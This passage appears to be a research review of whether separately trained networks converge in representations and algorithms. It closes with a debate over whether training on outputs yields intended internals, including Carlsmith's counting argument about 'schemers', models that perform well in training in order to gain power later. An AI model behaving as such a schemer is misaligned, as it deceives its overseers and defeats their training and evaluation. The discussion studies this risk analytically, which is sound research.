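To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the search over layers, and recorded the best score. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that unrelated representations exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.25.

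They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

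*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, the inputs are connected into a tree with the smallest possible total length, and the measure counts the connections that the two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968 across the same 204 pairs.

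They then gave each shared connection less weight the more its length differed between the two models:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

Here D is the rescaled length and τ sets the tolerance. The overlap of neighbours fell to 85.6% of its original value at τ = 1, to 39.2% at 0.1 and to 5.8% at 0.01, and the tree overlap fell almost as fast. The trend with capability also flattened. For these reasons, You and colleagues place the dividing line between relations and distances, not between local and global structure.

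The strict settings, however, penalize even small differences. At τ = 0.01, a connection whose two lengths differ by 10% counts for almost nothing. The result at τ = 1 is roughly what one would see if the lengths typically differed by 15 to 20%. The distances are then far from identical, but they could still be related. Even so, a match this close may not be impressive, because distances between points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

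Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, weakened both conclusions. The shortest tree always includes the connection from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the connections that the two models' trees shared. So the tree measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1 and is not strong evidence of global agreement.

They also traced the disappearance of the CKA trend partly to the calibration. The chance level of a best-of-all-layers score grows with the number of dimensions that the activations effectively use, so calibration can lower the scores of larger models more. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its original trend. Agreement on neighbours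 has remained after every correction so far, but whether vision and language models converge globally is an open question.

### Rotations between runs of one recipe

Networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds differ mainly in the coordinates of their representations. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that absolute coordinates differ between such networks, while the distances between the representations of different inputs remain consistent.

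Plain gradient descent should give the residual stream a random orientation. The starting weights usually come from a distribution with no preferred direction, and gradient descent has none either. Rotating the starting weights therefore rotates the whole run that follows, so every orientation is equally likely. Adam, the usual kind of optimizer for language models, breaks this symmetry because its separate step sizes can favour individual coordinates.

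McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the orientation in nine runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 numbers. He fitted the Procrustes rotation between pairs of runs on a batch of activations. These rotations were on average 31.99 from the identity matrix (no rotation), and a random rotation would give √(2 × 512) = 32.00. A random reordering of the 512 coordinates would give almost the same figure, so this distance alone doesn't rule out a reordering. But the fitted rotations were only about 7% closer to the best reordering than to the identity, as expected of random rotations. Any bias in Adam toward individual coordinates is evidently weak here.

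The orientation also drifts during training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia run, the middle of the network rotated by a distance of 16.81, about half the distance between separate runs.

McCann makes the stronger claim that a rotation accounts for most of the difference between runs. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one run. This second network represents each activation as a combination of a few features, then adds up the directions of those features to rebuild the activation. When applied to another run, it usually did worse than guessing the average activation, but after a single rotation it explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

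Yet he also reports that when he trained an autoencoder on each run, the decoder directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between a feature and its best match in another run. A random rotation should have destroyed this match. Each autoencoder had about 4,096 features, and a random direction in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.16 with the closest of 4,096 others.

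McCann attributes the conflict to decoders aligning while encoders read from a rotated frame. That doesn't resolve it, because the decoder directions use the same coordinates as the activations they rebuild, so if the activations rotate at random, the decoder directions must rotate too. At least one of the two numbers must therefore measure something other than learned features.

The autoencoders may all have started from the same random weights, with many decoder directions staying close to where they started. This would produce a high match between any two runs, whatever their features. McCann reports neither the autoencoders' starting weights nor a chance level for the match, so this is a guess. Starting each autoencoder from different weights would easily test it. Autoencoders with different starting weights often learn different features even on a single network, which makes a match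 of 0.91 between networks even more suspicious.

The success after rotation is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, the autoencoder explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the main directions of variation. A more demanding test checks whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both runs. On this test, the average correlation in Pythia rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, leaving much of the difference unexplained.

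This single-author preprint studies small models. Its evidence for a random orientation is good and agrees with the symmetry argument, but its evidence that runs learn the same individual features is much weaker.

### Whether the shape stays the same

A rotation preserves the shape of the cloud of points, but the loss alone does not require separate runs to produce the same shape. For example, rescaling network A's weights could make its rectangle nine times taller without changing the network's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reviews earlier theoretical research on networks that predict classes or words. That research implies only that their representations agree up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate.

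In linear networks, weight decay removes this freedom as it did in the toy network, so the representations from separate runs differ only by a rotation. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. They caution that some trained networks outside the assumptions of their theorems behave differently. Whether distances agree across runs depends on the training procedure, which selects among the linear maps that the last layer can undo.

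Separately trained language models often have representations that nearly match after a rotation. Murphy and Brostow looked for the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. They fitted a rotation between two models from different developers on 6,000 words, used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words, and added these to the second model's activations. The transferred directions had 92% of the steering effect achieved with the best linear map. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it tests whether the directions have the same effect in the second model.

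*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found something similar between a model trained only on English and one trained only on French. The task was to use an English sentence's representation to find its French translation. Accuracy was 0.2% without mapping one model's representations to the other's, and 88.7% after a single rotation, which worked better than more flexible maps.

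Starting weights can still affect the shape of the learned representations. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained some language models on logical derivations or other symbolic data, then trained all the models on the same 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The final models predicted text almost equally well, but in the middle layers, the model that began with logic had a noticeably lower CKA with the model trained only on text. Its weights at the start of text training were far from typical, so models that differ only in their random seeds may differ much less.

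### Neural collapse

Image classifiers provide a case in which one can calculate the shape in advance. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens when training continues after a classifier already labels every training example correctly. They called it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

- The last-layer activations of all training examples in a class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
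- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with its class mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The angle between the class means follows from the symmetry. Let K vectors of length 1 add up to zero, with the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and setting this to zero gives

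c = −1/(K − 1)

The value of c is −0.5 for three classes, whose means form an equilateral triangle, and −0.111 for ten. Every run that collapses fully reaches these angles, so the last layers of two such runs can differ only in overall size and rotation.

This precise configuration discards information about the inputs. In a collapsed classifier, the mean representation for cats is exactly as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks. Two collapsed networks have a CKA of 1 on their training images because they were trained on the same labels, whatever the images show, so this convergence comes from the loss rather than from the structure of reality.

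Later research found that the full pattern depends on how the network is trained. According to *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), it typically requires training to continue after the network reaches perfect accuracy on the training data, and weight decay appears necessary for it to emerge clearly. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the pattern also depends on the optimizer, and criticizes earlier theory for studying ideal solutions of oversimplified models. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) instead follows the training process, and proves that a three-layer model almost always reaches the first part of the pattern if training lasts long enough.

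Practical training often stops before the spread within classes disappears. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) measured this spread on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found it was still about a third the size of the class means. One reason it gives is that engineers stop training when accuracy on new images is best.

The symmetric pattern also requires equal numbers of examples in each class. With unequal numbers, each class still shrinks to a point, but the angles between the class means depend on the class sizes, and the means of several small classes can merge. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) proves that averaging the loss within each class before averaging over classes restores the symmetric pattern. So a small change in how the loss is averaged changes the shape that every run should reach.

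Language models cannot form the full pattern over their whole vocabulary, because K equally spaced means need K − 1 dimensions. A vocabulary of 32,000 would need 31,999 dimensions, and Pythia-70m has only 512.

### What a recipe fixes and what it leaves to the seed

The orientation of a representation depends on the seed, and changing that would take deliberate effort from designers. McCann gave five runs of his bracket model identical input and output weights and froze them. A steering direction for bracket depth from one run then worked equally well in the others, because the shared output weights fixed its meaning. But the layers in between still differed by a rotation of 9.4 to 10.7, compared with 11.3 for a completely random rotation.

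The training recipe largely determines which inputs a network represents as near each other. Even between image models and text models, some agreement about these neighbors remains after the similarity measure is calibrated, and separate runs of one recipe have much more in common than those models do. The evidence that the recipe also determines distances is less clear. In simple cases, weight decay and long training can fix the distances almost completely. In large models, rotating one run's representations gives a good approximation of another's, but researchers have rarely measured the error across many seeds.

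Separate runs are least certain to learn the same individual features. Two runs can place thousands of inputs in nearly the same arrangement and still divide it into different features, and the best correlations McCann found after rotation were well below those expected of identical features. A shared arrangement also does not imply that the same components produce it. In his bracket models, the effects of removing a component from one run and its counterpart from another had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69.

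## Whether separate runs learn the same algorithm

Two networks can arrange their inputs the same way and still compute different things from that arrangement. To compare algorithms, researchers have to list the intermediate quantities an algorithm computes, then check whether both networks compute them and use them the same way. Many networks count as running the same algorithm if the list is short, but almost none do if it includes every activation.

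Much of the evidence comes from modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3, because the count starts again after 12. Researchers give the network each number only as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn the rule from examples. Because mathematicians understand the task completely, researchers can check in detail how a network solves it.

### Two ways to add on a dial

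Trained networks often place the numbers around a circle in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol. On a 12-hour dial, each hour takes 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 5 at 150°. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a network that adds the angles of its two inputs, a method researchers now call the clock. For 10 and 5, the sum is 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3.

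The network stores positions as coordinates, so adding angles requires multiplication:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 300° and 150°, the first line gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which are the coordinates of 90°. Attention can do this calculation because it multiplies numbers computed from one symbol by weights computed from another.

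In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second method in networks whose attention they had fixed at a constant. This method, the pizza, averages the two points. The average of the points for 10 and 5 lies inside the circle, 0.26 from the centre in the direction 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3. The averages of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre. For example, the average of the points for 1 and 2 lies at 45°, opposite 225°, and doubling 45° also gives 90°. The method is called the pizza because the lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices.

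Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplication. If the average has coordinates X and Y, then |X| − |Y| is roughly the average's length times the cosine of the doubled angle. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine. For 10 and 5, X and Y are both −0.183, so the results are 0 and 0.26, which again point to 90°. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, with one handling positive inputs and the other negative.

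The pizza method fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. Both 10 and 4 and 11 and 5 average to the centre, although their answers are 2 and 4 respectively. A second circle with different spacing solves this. If each hour takes 60° on the second circle, 10 and 4 both land on 240°. The opposite direction, 60°, is the position of the answer, 2, on the first circle.

Zhong and colleagues found companion circles of this kind in a trained network. Their dial had 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still had averages close to the centre. The network was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle left in its embeddings, 91.4% with its three main circles, and 100% when the three companions were also included.

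### Which method a recipe produces

Both methods give every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins. With w as the angle per unit, the scores on one circle are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second line lowers the pizza method's score for the correct answer when the inputs are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this to classify networks automatically. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied among input pairs with the same difference, as a share of its overall variation. The share was 0.17 in a typical pizza network and 0.85 in a typical clock network. They also compared the gradients of the scores with respect to the two inputs' embeddings, which should match if the network averages its inputs. The average cosine similarity was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

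Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with an adjustable mixture of constant and learned attention. Networks with mostly constant attention used the pizza method, and those with mostly learned attention used the clock method, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to end up with the clock method. They suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention.

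The attention mixture and the width are part of the training recipe, so whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm depends mainly on the recipe. The seed matters more near the transition between the two algorithms, and some networks may use the clock on one circle and the pizza on another.

Many of the networks used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm in its standard form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, and for two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12%. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks used for later study. The test for circularity was strict, so it may have excluded some networks whose embeddings were almost circular. Even so, most of the debate about clocks and pizzas concerns a minority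 of the networks in this experiment.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both methods are versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour dial, the theorem lets us add 10 and 5 using only remainders. Dividing them by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, which add up to 0 after wrapping around. Dividing them by 4 leaves 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The sum is 3, because that is the only number on the dial that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4.

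This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime. The paper proposes that networks use approximate groups instead. Each unit responds to numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each circle therefore narrows the answer to a group of neighbours, and only the right answer belongs to all of these groups. In this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of computing membership in the groups.

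A network needs only a few circles to pick out the right answer. Each circle has a frequency, which is the number of turns made around it while counting through all the numbers once. The paper proves that if a network picks its frequencies at random, the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial. For 59 numbers, the bound implies that in at least half of the draws, four frequencies separate the right answer's score from all the others by a tenth of the maximum score. This fits the three to eight frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their networks.

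The main evidence is that the first-layer units have wave-shaped responses. Across many training settings, the researchers could replace these units with fitted waves without lowering accuracy. However, according to the paper's proof, any wave-shaped response satisfies its definition of an approximate group. The finding therefore rules out a memorized table of answers but cannot distinguish between two methods that both use waves.

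Even if all runs learn this algorithm, they can use different frequencies. Suppose we relabel every number n on the 59-hour dial as 2n, wrapping around past 59. Every correct sum stays correct, but the frequencies change. Random starting embeddings have the same distribution for every symbol, so if the training pairs are also chosen at random, every frequency is equally likely. Two runs could therefore use the same algorithm with no frequencies in common. This symmetry is weaker when the size of the dial is not prime. On a dial of 66, all the architectures more often used frequencies that give exact remainders on division by a factor of 66.

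Largely the same researchers later made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice. They model the input to a first-layer unit as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants. If φ equals ψ in every unit, the layer receives only the average of the two points, as in the pizza method. If φ and ψ are independent, the layer receives both positions separately. The constants mostly matched in networks with constant attention and in those with learned attention. They also matched in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, where two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in a group of units.

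This is good evidence that both kinds of network begin by averaging, but not that they are identical. The formula contains no product of a and b, so it rules out the clock by assumption. The argument therefore depends on how well real units fit the formula. Some units in the learned-attention networks also had a term that depends on a + b, as the clock would produce.

The paper's appendix also reports that the two kinds of network differ greatly in how well the gradients for the two inputs match. The statistical distance between them was 0.775, where 0 means no difference and the least similar architectures scored 1.35. Most plausibly, learned attention adds some multiplication to a method that is mostly averaging. Whether this makes it a different algorithm depends on whether the list of intermediate quantities includes the product.

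### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two and a way to undo each one. A more complex example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two research teams trained networks to combine these rearrangements and described different algorithms.

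In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks use a matrix for each rearrangement, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining rearrangements. To test a possible answer c, the network would multiply the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, then add up the diagonal of the result. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible total. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The diagonal of a rotation by θ adds up to 2 cos θ, which is twice the clock's score when θ = w(a + b − c).

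*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on S₅ and S₆ and found circuits based on subgroups, the smaller groups within a group. Each subgroup divides the group's elements into classes of equal size, called cosets. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five objects in S₅ can be sorted into five classes of 24 according to where they send the fifth object. If b moves this object to position 2, and a moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, then b followed by a moves it to position 4. A few such facts are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

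The two descriptions overlap more than they seem to. There are 25 possible facts of the form "object i goes to position j". If we write each as a list of 120 zeros and ones, the lists span 17 dimensions. One dimension is constant, and the entries of one family of 4 × 4 matrices span the other 16. Embeddings that contain these dimensions hold the information for either method, so researchers have to examine the later layers to see which method the network uses. Wilson Wu and colleagues set out to reconcile the two accounts in a 2025 paper.

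### Runs that generalize late or never

Networks on these tasks often memorize their training examples quickly but perform badly on new ones for a long time, then improve suddenly. Researchers call this grokking and use it to study whether runs with very different timing reach the same solution.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained 20 networks on S₅ with different seeds. All had memorized the training set by step 390, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 27,600 and 160,500. The researchers had calculated beforehand which parts of the embedding space could support a complete solution, and two 16-dimensional blocks tied as the smallest. All 20 networks favoured the same one, which is also the block used in the coset circuits.

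The frequencies on a 59-hour dial are interchangeable, but no relabelling of the rearrangements turns one of these blocks into the other. A recipe can therefore favour one block consistently, although Jeong and colleagues don't know why the same block always wins. The preference is easy to reverse. A random start puts about 13% of the embeddings' squared size in each block. When they raised the losing block's share to 15%, it won in three of ten runs, and at 18% it won in all ten.

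The networks shared a winning block but differed in how much of the embeddings' squared size it held. At the end of training, the median share was 90.5%, but in eight of the 20 runs it was only 33 to 58%, and those networks still generalized fully. The embeddings show only what information is available to the later layers, so the result doesn't establish that all 20 networks compute the answer in the same way.

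In other settings, chance affects whether a run finds a general solution at all. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) fine-tuned a tiny language model with 11,856 parameters on arithmetic tasks. Every run began from the same pretrained weights, so the seed determined only which examples the model saw and in what order. A run counted as a success if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out examples.

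One task was to compute ab + cd and give the last digit. Ten runs were trained with different seeds. None succeeded when the training set contained about 8% of all possible examples, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. The outcome is therefore almost certain when examples are scarce or plentiful, but depends on the seed when the amount is in between.

Even with the same seed, repeated runs did not always have the same outcome. Ootani changed the number of processor threads, which affects only the order of additions and therefore the rounding, and 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure. Moving from a CPU to a GPU switched 19 of 100. Neither change detectably affected the overall success rate, because about as many runs switched one way as the other.

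In some of Ootani's single runs, the number of threads or the type of processor had seemed to determine whether the model could grok at all. Both effects disappeared with more seeds. Because the model is small, Ootani could also check directly how it represented the digits, and the successful models did not arrange them on a clean circle. This single-author study does not identify the algorithm the successful models used instead.

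### Variation across thousands of recurrent networks

Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, updating a list of activations called the hidden state. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) trained 3,400 of them to find out what makes separate runs more or less alike. Each network learned one of four tasks: storing patterns of bits, comparing two values across a delay, generating sine waves, or tracking a position from a series of movements. Training continued until every network reached a similar, low error for its task.

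They measured the variation between networks at three levels:

- Behaviour: how much the outputs vary on sequences twice as long as those in training.
- Dynamics: how differently the hidden states change over time. The method compares the structure of their paths rather than the positions of individual points.
- Weights: how far apart the tables of recurrent weights are, after allowing for the order of the units.

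Of the three, the dynamics are the closest to an algorithm. For example, a network that stores a value by settling into a stable state has different dynamics from one that stores it in a repeating cycle.

| Change to the recipe | Behaviour | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less variation | Less variation | More variation |
| Stronger feature learning | More variation | Less variation | More variation |
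| Wider network | Less variation | Less variation | Less variation |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Less variation | Less variation | Less variation |

Huang and Rajan made the tasks harder by adding input and output channels, longer delays or extra objectives. Fewer methods can meet all the demands of a harder task, which would explain why the networks' dynamics became more alike. Huang and Rajan suggest that the weights differed more between networks because good solutions to harder tasks lie further apart in weight space.

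Part of the variation in weights may come from the measure. It corrects for the order of the units but not for the sign symmetry of the tanh units in these networks, so it counts sign flips that leave the network's output unchanged as differences. This spurious difference grows with the size of the learned weights, so it could account for some of the increase in variation on harder tasks.

Feature learning means that a network reshapes its activations to suit the task instead of relying on its initial random ones. Huang and Rajan strengthened it by dividing the output by a larger constant, which makes the weights change more during training. The networks' dynamics became more alike across runs, but their behaviour on longer sequences became more varied. One sentence in the article states that behaviour became less varied, but the figure and the surrounding discussion report an increase in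 variation. Huang and Rajan suspect that these networks fit the training task too closely. If so, separate runs can learn the same method for the training inputs and still extend it differently to new ones.

Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, so Huang and Rajan adjusted the training setup to keep it constant when they tested width. An engineer who only adds units might not see the same convergence.

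### Circuits in language models

Researchers cannot yet write down the complete algorithm of a language model, so they compare the circuits that perform narrow tasks. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads involved sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes.

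This is evidence of stability within a run and across model sizes, but not direct evidence of stability across seeds. Checkpoints from one run share a history, so they could agree even if a different seed would have led to a different algorithm. Agreement between sizes is more informative, because those models start from different weights. These comparisons also depend on which circuit the researchers pick, since several circuits can sometimes explain the same behaviour in one network.

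Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds directly. Their model had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, and each run had its own starting weights and data order. They measured how each head relates to each word fragment in its context:

χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

To estimate χ, researchers perturb the model's weights at random, favouring perturbations that keep the overall loss L low. ΔL is the change in overall loss when only one attention head's weights change, and ℓ is the loss on a fragment of text. A negative χ suggests that the head helps predict the fragment, and a positive χ that it makes the fragment less likely.

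Each fragment has 16 values, one per head. Wang and colleagues used these values to make a map that places similar fragments close together. The map looks like a snake, with separate regions for the beginnings of words, the ends of words, numbers, brackets and repeated sequences. Spaces and line breaks stick out on one side. In all four seeds, the same kinds of fragment tended to appear in the same regions, with some differences.

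Much of this shared layout may come from the training text. At the end of training, a single direction explained 95% of the variation in the most closely studied seed, and this direction orders fragments by their average χ across all heads. All four models learned from the same kind of text, so they could order fragments similarly even if the work was divided differently among their heads.

The region for repeated sequences is more specific evidence. It separates from the rest as the model develops induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. For example, if "the cat" came earlier, they predict "cat" after "the". In the seed studied most closely, the last two heads of the second layer are induction heads. The heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start of training, like hidden units, so which ones become induction heads depends on the seed.

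Matching heads may affect the output differently even when the maps are similar. To test this, researchers would have to disable the matching heads in each model and compare the results. When McCann did this for the components of his small bracket models, the effects matched only partly.

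## Whether training on outputs reaches the intended internals

Separate runs can agree closely and still all miss what their designers wanted, so the evidence on spread doesn't settle how good a recipe's aim is. A common argument holds that training on outputs has poor aim. It has four premises:

1. The loss scores only the network's outputs.
2. Many internal configurations produce the same outputs.
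3. Chance and the recipe's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit equally well, choose among these configurations. The designer's intention does not.
4. This process seldom picks the configuration the designer intended.

The first premise is nearly true of ordinary training, though penalties on the size of the weights are an exception, and some researchers add losses that act on the activations. The second is certainly true, because transformers can check a list either by sorting or by counting. The third needs a qualification, because designers choose the recipe, which shapes the inductive bias. Replacing learned attention with constant attention moved networks from the clock algorithm towards the pizza algorithm, so a designer who knew this in advance could have aimed for either.

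None of this implies the fourth premise. Infinitely many pairs of weights solve the two-weight problem, yet gradient flow from a small, balanced, positive start always reaches the same one. If the designer wanted that pair, training on outputs would find it every time. Neural collapse is a similar case in practical classifiers, because the last layer's geometry can be calculated before training begins. How often training misses the intended internals is an empirical question, and most of the disagreement is about how to estimate it.

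### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superhuman AI. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that when people demand a new ability from an AI, no engineer chooses the solution, and people instead get "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer" that adjusts a hundred billion numbers by trial and error.

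*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, gives reasons to expect a bad answer. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. Everything natural selection passed on to them had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which left no room for a complete guide to when betrayal is safe. Genes that made people care about their friends produced most of the same behaviour in less space. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so it has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns and much less need for such a shortcut. A network can also learn to predict what friendly people say without being friendly, just as one can predict what a drunk person will say without drinking.

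Llama 3.1 405B, the language model Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. But capacity only sets an upper limit on how complicated a solution can be. Both writers grant that gradient descent is somewhat biased towards simple solutions but argue that natural selection is much more so. They measure neither bias, so their conclusion depends on the strength of a bias that others have tried to measure.

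They also say that running evolution twice from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results. This is a claim about spread, or how much results vary between runs, and evolution over hundreds of millions of years is a poor guide to how much two training runs with the same data and architecture would differ. The claim about aim, or whether training reaches the intended internals, doesn't depend on spread, because every run could learn to imitate friendliness in the same way.

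Some critics reply that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. People controlled the surroundings in which wolves' descendants became dogs, and breeders kept the animals that behaved well around humans. Developers likewise choose the training text and rewards, and can change both when they dislike the result. Dogs also changed internally, and have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, although no breeder measured cortisol.

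The reply weakens the pessimistic premise by showing that selecting on behaviour can change internals for the better, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Dog breeders started from a social animal and adjusted tendencies it already had, so the outcome depended heavily on the starting point. They also judged dogs in situations much like those the dogs would later live in, while developers may want a network to behave well in situations that training never covered.

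*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another critique of the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute. Their forecast about superhuman AI is hard to test today. But their narrower claim, that training on outputs seldom produces the intended internals, can be tested whenever someone can say what those internals are.

### The counting argument

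People often support the pessimistic premise with a counting argument. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this pattern to scheming in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training because doing so will help it gain power later. Almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal would give a model this motive, whereas a model that performs well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. Among models that earn high reward, there are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

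Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled", but thinks a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers rests on some version of counting. Even the argument that schemers can have simpler goals depends on counting, because the supposed advantage comes from having so many goals to choose from. He finds this simplicity argument less persuasive, partly because the gain in simplicity seems small.

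Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parody of the counting argument. By the same reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that merely memorizes its training data. There are "more" such networks than ones that generalize, because memorizers can do anything on new inputs while networks that generalize have to compute fairly specific functions.

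One example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, which makes 19,999^100,000,000 possible answer tables, a number with about 430 million digits. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems removes only about 4,267 of those digits. If every remaining table were equally likely, a network would get one new problem in 19,999 right, or 0.005%. But networks trained on these problems do generalize, and wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, even though they can represent more of the tables that fit the training problems and get new ones wrong.

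An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, cited by Belrose and Pope, shows that networks can represent the bad tables. Goldstein's group added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for failing on held-out data. The resulting "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on new data. Many of them lay close in weight space to the path of an ordinary training run, which ended at 98.5% accuracy on new data.

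The parody refutes any argument that infers the probability of alternatives directly from their number. Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when nothing favours any of them. The probabilities then depend on how the outcomes are divided. For the networks that check a list for duplicates, sorting has a probability of one half if each method counts as one outcome, but counting the hundreds of hard-coded variants could give almost any other figure.

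The parody doesn't show that training finds the intended internals. Memorizers fail on held-out data, and researchers have spent decades discarding training methods that produce them. The unintended networks that worry Carlsmith would do well on that data. A network that uses surgical ink as a sign of cancer generalizes very well to new pictures from the same clinic. Success on held-out data shows that training strongly favours some solutions, but not whether the favoured solution is the one the designer intended.

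Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a definite goal that training could get wrong. They see talk of goals as a way of summarizing patterns of behaviour, and they compare the worry to a puzzle about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies would catch just as many by snapping at small black dots, so its evolution doesn't determine which it is "really" aiming at. They conclude that evolution and gradient descent have the easier task of producing systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

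This may be right about goals, but the difficulty remains. If an experimenter flicks black pellets past the frog in a laboratory, what it eats depends on whether its visual system responds to dots or to something more specific to flies. One can describe that difference as a fact about circuits without mentioning goals.

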